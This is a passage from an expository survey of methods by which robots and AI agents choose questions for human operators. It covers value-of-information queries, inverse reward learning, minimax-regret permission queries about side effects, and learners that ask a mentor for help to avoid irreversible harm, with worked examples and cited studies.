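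Researchers can also check afterwards whether a robot asked the right questions, at least when a computer can solve the planning problem exactly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this for language-model agents with a benchmark called Ask2Decide. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while a simulated operator holds the missing facts and answers only questions about specific objects. A solver labels each missing fact with its regret, which measures how much worse the plan would be if the agent didn't know that fact. These labels make it possible to judge whether a question was worth asking without relying on anyone's opinion or the agent's own beliefs.

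## Choosing what kind of question to ask

Expected myopic gain can rank only the questions that the designer has put on the robot's list. The robot in the factory yard could ask about the same crossing in at least five ways, which differ in what the robot learns from the answer and in how hard the operator has to think.

| Form of query | Example in the yard | What the answer reveals | What it demands of the operator | When it suits |
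|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the world | "How often does somebody step out at the gate at this hour?" | One number or condition in the robot's picture of what its actions lead to | Knowing the place, and often a feel for probabilities | The operator can see or has measured what the robot can't |
| Value of an outcome | "How many minutes of delay is it worth to avoid making someone step aside?" | One reward | Putting a number on a preference | Few outcomes, and a common unit such as time or money |
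| Action in a given state | "Two people are at the gate. What would you do?" | Indirectly, which rewards would make that action the best one | Imagining being at the controls | The operator has driven the robot, or could |
| Choice among *k* options | "Forecourt, back lane, or wait ten minutes?" | Which plan is best, but not why | Foreseeing how each plan would turn out | The robot can ask only once and has few serious options |
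| Comparison of two trajectories | Two short clips of the robot passing pedestrians | How the operator trades off whatever differs between the clips | Watching both and spotting the difference | Preferences about movement that are hard to put into words |

Questions about facts and values are the easiest for the robot to use, because each answer goes into one place in the model. They can be hard for a person to answer, since few operators know the chance of a collision to within a factor of ten. The designer can make them easier by having the robot ask only whether a number is above some threshold, such as the 3 in 10,000 in the yard. Cohn and colleagues called this a bound query in their 2014 paper.

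A robot can also learn facts from a question that doesn't mention them. *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a worker who moves from a familiar robot to a new one, which may topple if it turns with its torso raised or its arm out. To find out whether the worker knows this, the robot asks how to get from room A to room B. If the worker gives the shortest plan they think will work, "move" shows that they know of neither danger, and "crouch, tuck, move" shows that they know of both. This one question therefore distinguishes all four combinations of what the worker might know. As with any question of fact, however, the robot learns only what the worker believes, so it should not conclude from the answer "move" that it is safe to turn with its arm out.

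### Working out what the operator wants from what they would do

People often find it easier to say what they would do than to explain why. An action query describes a state and asks which action the operator would take if they were driving the robot by remote control. The robot need not be in that state or ever reach it. Cohn, Durfee and Singh adapted EMG to action queries in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011).

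The operator's answer is an action, but the robot is unsure about rewards. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, connects the two. The robot keeps a list of possible reward functions $r$, each with a probability. For each of them it calculates $Q^*(s,a,r)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. It then assumes that the operator is more likely to name an action the better that action is:

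$$P(a \mid r, s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,r)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',r)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ expresses how reliable the robot takes the operator to be. At zero, the operator answers at random, and at high values they almost always name the best action. When the answer arrives, the robot multiplies the old probability of each reward function by the probability that it would have produced that answer, and rescales:

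$$P(r \mid a, s) \propto P(a \mid r, s)\, P(r)$$

Suppose the yard robot meets two people at the gate and can either drive on or wait (the numbers are again invented). It starts with a 50% probability that the operator minds a little when people have to step aside, and a 50% probability that the operator minds a lot. If the operator minds a little, driving on is worth 10 and waiting 8. If the operator minds a lot, driving on is worth 2 and waiting 7. The operator answers "wait". With $\alpha = 0.5$, an operator who minds a little would give this answer 27% of the time, and one who minds a lot would give it 92% of the time, so the probability that the operator minds a lot rises from 50% to 77%. With $\alpha = 2$, it rises from 50% to 98%.

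This one answer affects the robot's plans everywhere people might have to step aside, which is a big advantage over asking for the reward of a single state. But if both kinds of operator were equally likely to wait, the robot would learn nothing from hearing "wait". The method also assumes the robot knows what outcome the operator expects from each action. If an operator said "wait" because the brakes are worn, the robot would misjudge how much they care about pedestrians.

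### Why asking about the greatest uncertainty can waste questions

A robot that can ask about any state needs a way to pick one. Active Sampling, a method that Lopes, Melo and Montesano published in 2009, picks the state in which the robot is least sure what the operator would do. It looks up the best action under every possible reward function and measures how much these actions differ. This is quick because the robot never has to make a new plan. But it doesn't account for whether the robot is likely to reach that state or whether a mistake there would do any harm. For example, if the yard robot had no idea on which side the operator would pass a stack of pallets, and was 90% sure what they would do at the gate, it would ask about the pallets.

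Cohn and colleagues compared the two methods in Puddle World, a grid of 441 squares. Two spots on the grid spread reward or penalty around them, and the robot had to work out each spot's location and type from 2,500 possibilities. A simulated operator always named the best action. After each of up to five questions, the researchers measured how much less the robot's plan was worth than the operator's.

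EMG's first question was the best at every discount factor, as the theory predicts. Results after that depended on how far ahead the robot had to look. With a discount factor of 0.2, only the next step or two matters much. EMG stayed ahead for all five questions because it asked about squares near the start, while Active Sampling did about as well as random questions. At 0.9, EMG was ahead from the second question to the fourth. At 0.99, Active Sampling overtook it on the fourth and fifth, which can happen because EMG chooses each question as if it were the last. At 0.999, EMG led again. The robot collects reward at its goal for so long that crossing the puddle hardly affects the total, so EMG asked about the area around the goal and did not ask about the puddle.

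In the driving simulation mentioned earlier, the robot had to learn which of 1,000 sets of weights described the operator's feelings about colliding, tailgating and trailing. EMG did better than Active Sampling only when it had enough computing time. Larger sets of candidate questions kept improving EMG's results but not Active Sampling's, so Active Sampling's criterion, rather than a lack of candidates, limited its results.

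In a study with 22 people, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* tested a simulated car that asked participants to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes to overtake. When the car asked according to the value of information, it asked 8.2 questions on average and never asked the same question twice in a row. When it asked whenever it was uncertain, it averaged 10.3 questions and repeated itself 8.5 times. Participants rated the value-based car 5.3 out of 7 for asking at important moments, compared with 4.0 for the uncertainty-based car. Their other four ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two cars.

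### Offering a few plans to choose from

Cohn, Singh and Durfee's 2014 theorem, that a single question with *k* possible answers might as well offer *k* decisions, has a simple proof. For any question with *k* answers, the robot can work out which decision it would make after each answer and ask the operator to choose among those decisions instead. For example, the plaza robot might want to ask whether it is before four o'clock, planning to take the short route if so and the long route if not. It could instead ask, "Short route or long?" An operator who can see the plaza will then pick the better route even on a busy morning or a quiet afternoon. The new question is worth at least as much as the original because the operator chooses knowing the facts, while the robot would have known only whether it was before four.

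The theorem fails when the robot can ask more than one question. Suppose any of four plans, A, B, C and D, could be the best, and the robot may ask two questions with two answers each. If it asks the operator to choose between A and B, and then between the winner and C, it never learns about D. It should first ask whether the best plan is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and then which plan in that pair is better. Cohn and colleagues prove that these "decision-set" queries are enough for a sequence of any length. They also acknowledge that people would struggle to answer them unless each set matches a category they already recognize, such as "routes past the gate".

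An exhaustive search for the best four options to offer, out of 100 possible decisions, has to compare about 3.9 million sets. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the option that helps most, examines fewer than 400 candidates. Viappiani and Boutilier showed in 2010 that the resulting question, with $k$ options, has at least $1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$ of the value of the best one. This bound is 75% for two options and 68% for four, and it never falls below 63%.

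When a robot plans with an MDP, each decision is a whole policy, and even the nine-square grid from the earlier experiments has 65,536 policies. To avoid listing them all, Zhang and colleagues' robot chooses the options for its question one at a time, each time solving an optimization problem to find the policy that adds most to those already in the question.

That leaves a question no operator could read, since a policy prescribes an action for every state. So the robot treats it as an ideal and looks for a question that people can answer and that gives away nearly the same information. If $q^*_\Pi$ is the ideal question and $Q$ the set of answerable ones, it asks

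$$q = \arg\min_{q \in Q} H(q^*_\Pi \mid q)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the operator's choice of policy that would remain after the robot heard the answer to $q$. Each answerable question in the experiments was a set of short trajectories from a common starting point, and the simulated operator picked the trajectory closest to what they would have done.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a world where a robot collects rocks, only some of which the operator wants. When the robot could show only two trajectories, their method beat two earlier ones, one that chose the question that would change the robot's beliefs most and one that chose trajectories that differed as much as possible. The lead was larger when some of the possible reward functions had higher stakes than others, and it shrank as the robot showed more trajectories at a time. A robot that could ask many two-way questions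 did better by halving the list of possible reward functions each time.

In one driving test, the simulated operator might be a considerate driver or one who likes hitting other cars. The useful comparison is between driving straight into the car ahead and going round it. The method that looked for the largest difference instead showed the robot passing on the far left and on the far right, which doesn't reveal which kind of driver the operator is.

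### What people find easy to answer

Comparing pairs of clips is simple but slow. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave, including how fast it should move and how close it should come. A complete set of comparisons was 153 pairs, and participants compared about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. A questionnaire took them about four minutes. Commenting freely on a video took about six, but they found it less demanding than the questionnaire, mentally and physically. A robot that picked only informative pairs would need far fewer than 153, though Shankar and colleagues think even that would be too many for people with severe impairments.

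Starting with a demonstration reduces the number of comparison questions a robot needs to ask. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses demonstrations as a rough guide to what a person wants and comparisons to refine it. It proves that, under its model of how people demonstrate, a robot that selects comparisons by information gain learns at least as much by asking them after the demonstrations as before.

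Demonstrations have gaps, however. Somebody who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup level but forget to keep it away from a person at the table. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot identifies the features that the demonstrations neglected, discards what it had inferred about them, and chooses pairs of clips that differ in those features. It also tells the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way and explaining them each improved the rewards that the robot learned from ten comparisons, and doing both helped more than the sum of the separate effects. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload.

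Even so, participants did not significantly prefer having the explanation, and one was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the rest. The same problem appeared in simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explained questions at first improved the learned rewards and then made them worse, because an answer about one feature doesn't show how it trades off against the others. Participants also had an advantage because the researchers told the robot which features were neglected, whereas a working robot has to detect this itself and will sometimes get it wrong.

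The choice of clips affects how easily people can answer, as well as what the robot learns. In *CRED* (2026), people who made six comparisons per task rated its pairs 6.0 out of 7 for ease of choosing, compared with 4.5 and 5.0 for pairs from two other methods.

### When people want to hear from the robot

The same question can be welcome or irritating depending on when the robot asks it. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognize figures made of two paper shapes, such as a "house" (a pink triangle on top of a square). In one session Simon asked nothing. In the others it asked after every example, only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, or only when the teacher invited questions.

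When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 teachers conveyed the figure exactly, and teachers tended to overestimate how much Simon had learned. The sessions with questions gave significantly better results, and all three kinds did about equally well. The questions saved no time, because teachers then underestimated how much Simon had learned and kept teaching after it had finished learning. Part of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone did the session without questions first, and each kind of session used a different figure.

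Two thirds of the teachers preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide when to ask. Some felt bombarded when Simon asked every time. Yet the teachers answered a larger share of its questions in that session than in the other two, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so some of its questions requested an intermediate step that taught it nothing. These questions were more common in the other two sessions, and many teachers noticed and ignored them. Inviting questions also depends on the person remembering to do so, and some teachers forgot.

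Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012), studied what a robot learner should ask. They distinguish questions about whether an attempt is correct, requests for a demonstration, and questions about a feature of the task, such as whether the robot may pour salt from any height. When volunteers played the robot, about 82% of their questions concerned features, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. Georgia Tech, where the two worked, reported that 72% of participants also considered these the smartest questions when the robot Simon asked them. The 72% figure reflects how smart the questions seemed and doesn't measure how much the answers improve the robot's plan.

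### Putting the question into words

Language models now let robots ask questions in ordinary sentences. According to *PARAssist* (2026), service robots mostly need to clarify which object or place the person means, or what kind of help they want. A language model without further guidance doesn't always ask about these well. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, use the model only to word the question, not to choose its topic.

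One system lists the color, size, shape and material of every object that might be the right one, along with any writing or pictures on it. It then calculates how much each attribute would narrow the choice. If four drinks are equally likely and two are one color and two another, asking about color removes one bit of uncertainty. If all four have different labels, asking about the label removes both bits. When attributes tie, the system uses a ranking from a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture, closed it and ranked what they remembered. Writing ranked first for books and drinks, color ranked first for cups, and size ranked last for everything.

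For a shelf of books, the system asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" People's answers to its questions identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the model wrote its question freely and 73.7% when it had to ask about a single attribute of its choice. People also found the system's questions the easiest to answer. The test conditions were favorable, though, because one good question was enough for each scene and any object that the vision software had missed was left out. The system also doesn't consider how bad each mistake would be. That does little harm when one wrong book is about as bad as another, but it would make the system poorly suited to choosing between routes past a gate.

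Open questions can elicit answers that the robot would never have listed as options. *OntoPlan* (2026) tests a household planner on ten vague instructions, including one to put the coffee cups back where they came from. The planner asked where that was. It failed when it received a fixed automatic reply, and succeeded when a user told it that the cups belonged in the kitchen on another floor. When asked to fetch the new juice, it offered two candidates by their database labels, "juice_357" and "juice_381", along with their color, material and room. The user understood, but few people outside a laboratory would expect a robot to use such labels.

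The robot can also show the person what it has understood before it acts. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that responds to requests such as "tidy the desk up" by asking where things should go, then generates a picture of the finished scene for the person to approve or correct. Six people rated how well the pictures matched what they wanted on a scale up to 5. An image model that asked no questions scored 1.4, and the chatbot scored 2.9. The same image model scored 3.0 when given the chatbot's clarified instructions, so the improvement came from the questions, not from better drawing. The models date from early 2025 and no robot moved anything, but a score of about 3 after a full conversation suggests that a final check is useful.

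## Asking permission when harm must be ruled out

A robot that asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking will sometimes accept a small chance of serious harm to avoid a short interruption, as the plaza robot did at 95% confidence. The designer could give the harm more weight, but only after thinking of it, and owners seldom list everything they would mind losing.

Another approach is to let the robot change only what it knows it has permission to change and require it to ask about everything else, instead of assigning a numerical penalty to harm.

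### Treating silence as a refusal

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sets out this rule for robots whose errands have side effects. It describes each state by features, such as the robot's position, whether a door is open and whether a carpet is clean. The robot knows that it may change "free" features and must leave "locked" ones alone. Features that nobody has mentioned are "unknown", and the robot treats them all as locked until the operator gives permission.

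The robot can find its best plan under this rule by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum subject to constraints. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the robot will take action $a$ in state $s$, and let $S_{\text{off}}$ be the set of states in which some locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The robot solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } s \in S_{\text{off}}$$

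together with constraints that keep the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. No reward, however large, can buy a visit to a state in $S_{\text{off}}$.

The ban is absolute, which causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. In the factory yard, the robot believed that the forecourt carried a collision risk of 1 in 100,000. Because that is more than zero, the rule would have kept the robot off the forecourt and every other route where somebody might step out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, mention a looser version that limits visits to unsafe states. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the robot could drive again, but it would also have taken the forecourt at four o'clock, when the true risk was 1 in 1,000, because the limit works only if the robot's estimate is right.

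### Choosing one question when a safe plan exists

In an invented example modelled on theirs, a robot has to carry laundry from the cellar to a bedroom. It doesn't know whether it is allowed to open the hall door (which might let the cat out), move a box (which might hold something fragile), or dirty the living-room rug. It knows it is allowed to go through the garden.

| Route | Minutes | Unknown features it changes |
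|---|---|---|
| Hall, moving the box | 3 | door, box |
| Living room | 4 | rug |
| Hall, squeezing round the box | 7 | door |
| Garden | 12 | none |

The robot first works out which features could matter. It plans as if it had permission for everything, finds the three-minute route, and lists the door and the box. It then plans again with the door or the box locked, finds the route over the rug, adds the rug to the list, and continues until no combination of locked features turns up a new one. It never lists or asks about a vase in the study, because moving the vase doesn't shorten any route. In the worst case, the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by skipping combinations whose best plan the robot has already found. In their example, which has four relevant features, this removes 11 of the 16 combinations.

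Now suppose the owner will put up with one question about two features. Let $q$ be the features in the question, $c$ the features the owner would really allow the robot to change, and $u(q,c)$ the value of the best plan open to the robot once it has the answer. The maximum regret of the question is

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\; \big[\, u(q',c) - u(q,c) \,\big]$$

where $q'$ can be any other question of the same size. In other words, the robot imagines an adversary who picks the owner's wishes and a rival question to make $q$ look as bad as possible. It then asks the question whose maximum regret is smallest, known as the minimax-regret query.

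| Question about | Maximum regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| rug and door | 4 minutes | The owner would allow the door and the box but not the rug, so the robot takes 7 minutes instead of 3 |
| door and box | 8 minutes | The owner would allow only the rug, so the robot takes 12 minutes instead of 4 |
| rug and box | 9 minutes | The owner would allow the door and the box but not the rug, so the robot takes 12 minutes instead of 3 |

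The robot should ask about the rug and the door. A greedy method would start from the quickest route and ask about the door and the box, a choice with twice the maximum regret.

The calculation uses no probabilities. That helps when nobody knows how likely the owner is to care about the rug, but it also means the robot will ask about it even if nearly every owner would refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The robot received a penalty of up to 1 for crossing each bare square and none for crossing a carpet, so permission to cross carpets could reduce its total penalty. A carpet-free path around the edge was always open. Their algorithm found a minimax-regret query every time. Exhaustive search did too, but its running time rose so steeply with the number of carpets in a question that they report it only for questions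 about one, two or three carpets.

The greedy method often did as well as Zhang and colleagues' method with short questions but fell behind with longer ones. The gap was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. Once a question covered nearly all the carpets, even a random choice did well. When the simulated user had a known probability of granting permission, Zhang and colleagues' method still beat the greedy one unless permission was very unlikely, when asking seldom helped, or nearly certain, when the greedy method caught up.

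Permission often comes with conditions in practice, as when an owner might let the robot open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. When the researchers added this possibility, the greedy method used both parts of its question on one door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether it could leave it open. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step.

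Larger problems require approximations, which the robot uses only to choose its question. It computes the plan it will carry out separately, with every constraint in force, so a bad approximation wastes the operator's time but doesn't make the robot less safe.

### Searching for a safe plan, or for proof that none exists

If somebody has locked the garden gate, the laundry robot has no route that it knows to be safe. It could avoid breaking any rules by staying in the cellar, but then the laundry wouldn't get moved. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues therefore also requires the robot to reach its goal, and lets it ask the operator about one feature at a time. The robot stops asking when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists. If none exists, it tells the operator that it can't do the job safely. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free, and tries to ask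 as few questions as possible on average.

In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has two routes to the bedroom, both through the hall door. One also requires moving the box, and the other crosses the rug. The robot estimates the chance of permission at 50% for the door and 60% each for the box and the rug.

The robot needs fewer questions on average if it asks about the door first. Half the time the owner refuses, and the robot is finished after one question because both routes need the door. Otherwise, it asks about the box and, only if the owner refuses that, about the rug. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions. If the robot instead pursues the plan most likely to be acceptable and asks about its most promising feature, here the box or the rug, the average is 2.24.

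To find good questions in larger problems, the robot keeps two lists. The first contains the set of features each plan would change, here {door, box} and {door, rug}. If every set on it contains a locked feature, no safe plan exists. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block every plan if they were all locked, here {door} and {box, rug}. If every set on it contains a free feature, the robot has a safe plan. Any answer makes progress on one list or the other. A "yes" about the door leaves only {box, rug} to check on the second list, and a "no" rules out both plans.

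The simpler of the paper's two scoring rules adds up the expected progress on the two lists, each as a share of what remains. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

This rule can favor the less likely outcome. If the chance of permission is 90% for the door but only 10% each for the box and the rug, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. But the chance that any safe route exists is only about 17%, so the robot should expect to prove that none exists, and the quickest way to do that is to ask about the box and the rug. The second scoring rule accounts for this probability and needs an average of 2.09 questions.

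In tests on a six-by-six grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, with 200 random layouts per setting, the robot asked close to the fewest possible questions under both rules. With 14 carpets, finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, and the two rules took far less. A simpler rule, which picked the question most likely to settle the matter, did about as well when the chances of permission varied widely but much worse for some narrower ranges. The second scoring rule also came closest to the minimum on a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to build its lists and they were incomplete.

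Both papers assume that permissions are independent, so a robot that is forbidden to move one box will still ask about the identical box next to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that the owner is sure to treat alike.

### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

Unlike the laundry robot, which knew what its actions would do and lacked only permission, a robot in unfamiliar surroundings may not know which actions are dangerous. The robot can't safely find out by trying them if a mistake is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of a learner's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no method of learning by trial can guarantee a good result.

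Most mathematical guarantees for learning avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error, either because someone periodically resets it or because it can always get back to where it was. Other guarantees measure only how well the learner does from wherever it has ended up. A learner in Hell can fully meet that standard, because it can't do any better there.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had earlier studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. When asked, the mentor shows the action they would take in the present situation. The learner's payoff $\mu_t$ at step $t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives its overall chance of getting through all $T$ steps. The regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the learner's:

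$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation, $y_t$ the learner's action and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. The product makes this standard much stricter than the usual one, which only requires the average error per step to shrink. A robot that runs a 0.1% risk at every step has a tiny average error, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero as $T$ grows.

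Their key assumption is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They call this local generalization:

$$\big|\,\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\big| \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Acting in situation $x$ on what the mentor taught in situation $x'$ can therefore cost at most $L$ times the distance between the two.

This is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner whose rate of questions falls to zero can meet an environment in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. To build such an environment, they divide the range of possible situations into many sections and choose the right action for each independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. They use more sections than the learner has questions, so it has to guess in most of them. They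 also keep the number of sections well below the number of steps, because with as many sections as steps, local generalization would make each wrong guess do so little harm that the learner could survive them all.

The problem becomes solvable if the learner knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's and that it could learn in the ordinary setting, where errors are recoverable. The learner keeps a weight for each policy in the family, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor on a few randomly chosen steps to keep improving the weights. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took that action.

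The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance rule keeps each mistake cheap. The 2025 paper expresses this in one line for the summed version of the regret, which adds up the extra risk over all the steps. If the learner makes at most $R$ mistakes in expectation and asks whenever the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, its regret is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,R$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the robot safer but requires more questions, because it has to cover the space of situations with answers no more than about $\varepsilon$ apart. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, that can take on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ answers. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles that number when $n$ is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when $n$ is 10.

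A robot can avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful, and the 2024 paper left open whether the learner could also earn a high reward. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can, using the same algorithm, in MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into Hell is still judged against a mentor who may have avoided it.

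The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. The first is how much worse the learner's situations are than the mentor's, assuming it acts as the mentor would in each. The second is how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's would be in the situations it reaches. The first part is at most $T$ times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, and the second is at most equal to that regret, so the total is at most $T+1$ times that regret. Since that regret shrinks towards zero, the average shortfall per step does too.

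The rate is slow. Both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

With all the constants set to 1, a robot that describes its situation with one number would ask on about 3% of its first million steps. With ten numbers, it would ask on about 53%. With a thousand numbers, which is few for a camera image, it would ask on more than 99%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

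### A pessimist with a mentor

A robot can also stay safe by assuming the worst about anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that assigns a probability to each of infinitely many possible worlds. At each step, it selects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold $\beta$, say 95%, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds.

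Such an agent would never explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to hand over control, the agent draws a possible world and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over approaches zero.

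Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that is not too complex to compute, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, unless the mentor is acting, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent gave to the true world at the start, and $c_E$ depends on the event.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once $E$ happens. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the imaginary world's probability stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true world's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always includes the imaginary world among those it considers. Causing $E$ is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

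Nobody has to describe $E$ in advance or even think of it, which is a great advantage over a list of features. But the computation is infeasible except in very simple cases, and the bound requires extreme pessimism. If $c_E\, w(\mu)$ is one in a million, the agent has to consider all but a hundred-millionth of its beliefs to reach 99% safety. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts out assigning a much higher probability to the true world.

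A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that they could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore risks a large loss for little gain if it tries anything new. The agent maximizes expected reward, but hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

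They prove that the agent's own planning never brings about an event with a short, computable description unless a mentor has already done so. Unlike the 2020 result, theirs allows several mentors, has a safety bound that doesn't weaken when the world is complex, and includes a rate at which the agent's performance catches up with its best mentor's. Out of the first $T$ steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor grows more slowly than about $T^{2/3}$.

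The mentors would be busy for a long time. Under the theorem's schedule, after a million steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a 1% chance per step of handing control to a mentor, who then acts for about 230 steps. A mentor would therefore still be acting about 70% of the time.

### Asking for safety labels between runs

A mentor has to be on hand during the task, but in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) let the robot save its questions for afterwards. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's belongings. Between runs, it shows the owner situations it has met and asks whether a given action would have been safe in each. The owner answers only yes or no, which is easier than rating the danger but gives the robot less information. A set of ratings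 can show that danger rises towards the stairs. With yes-or-no answers, the robot may learn that one spot is safe and another, nearer the stairs, is unsafe, but remain unsure about the spots between them.

The SABRE method starts with a family of possible rules for what is safe and discards every rule that contradicts the operator's answers. During a run, the robot takes only actions that all the remaining rules allow. It seeks out situations where those rules conflict, using routes that all of them allow, and asks about these situations rather than waiting to come across them while cleaning. It learns to clean efficiently only once little conflict remains.

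Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action, even while learning, if the true rule belongs to the family and the robot knows at least one safe way to behave, such as not moving. They also prove that, with high probability, its final policy is close to the best safe one. The number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of runs. Cutting the allowed shortfall from 10% to 1% takes at least ten times as many runs but only about twice as many answers.

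An experiment, repeated five times, tested SABRE in a small simulated world with four actions and five steps per run. Over 7,000 runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions, reached a nearly optimal reward, and asked about roughly 0.2% of the situations and actions it encountered. Its rewards were poor for most of that time because the route that taught it most about safety gave little reward. An ordinary learning algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions along the way.

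### What has to be true for the guarantees to hold

The methods that a robot could run today require someone to describe the possible harms in advance, and most of the methods that don't require this need too much computation to run. Zhang and colleagues' robot protects only the features on its list. If the list includes the hall door but not the cat, an owner who says "yes, you can open it" may be thinking of draughts and not of the cat getting out. SABRE needs a family of rules that contains the right one, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no such description, but nobody can build it for a real house.

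In Zhang and colleagues' work and in SABRE, the operator judges whether a change or an action is acceptable, while a mentor only has to act. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Demonstrations are therefore safer than judgments when the danger is hard to see, though they take more of the person's time.

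All these guarantees depend on how accurate the human's answers are. If an owner says by mistake that the robot may move the box, the box becomes a free feature and the robot never asks about it again. One wrong label can make SABRE permanently discard the true rule, and its guarantee of no unsafe actions then no longer holds. Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but their theorem then guarantees only that the robot will be nearly as safe as that mentor. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up the application if no such person exists.

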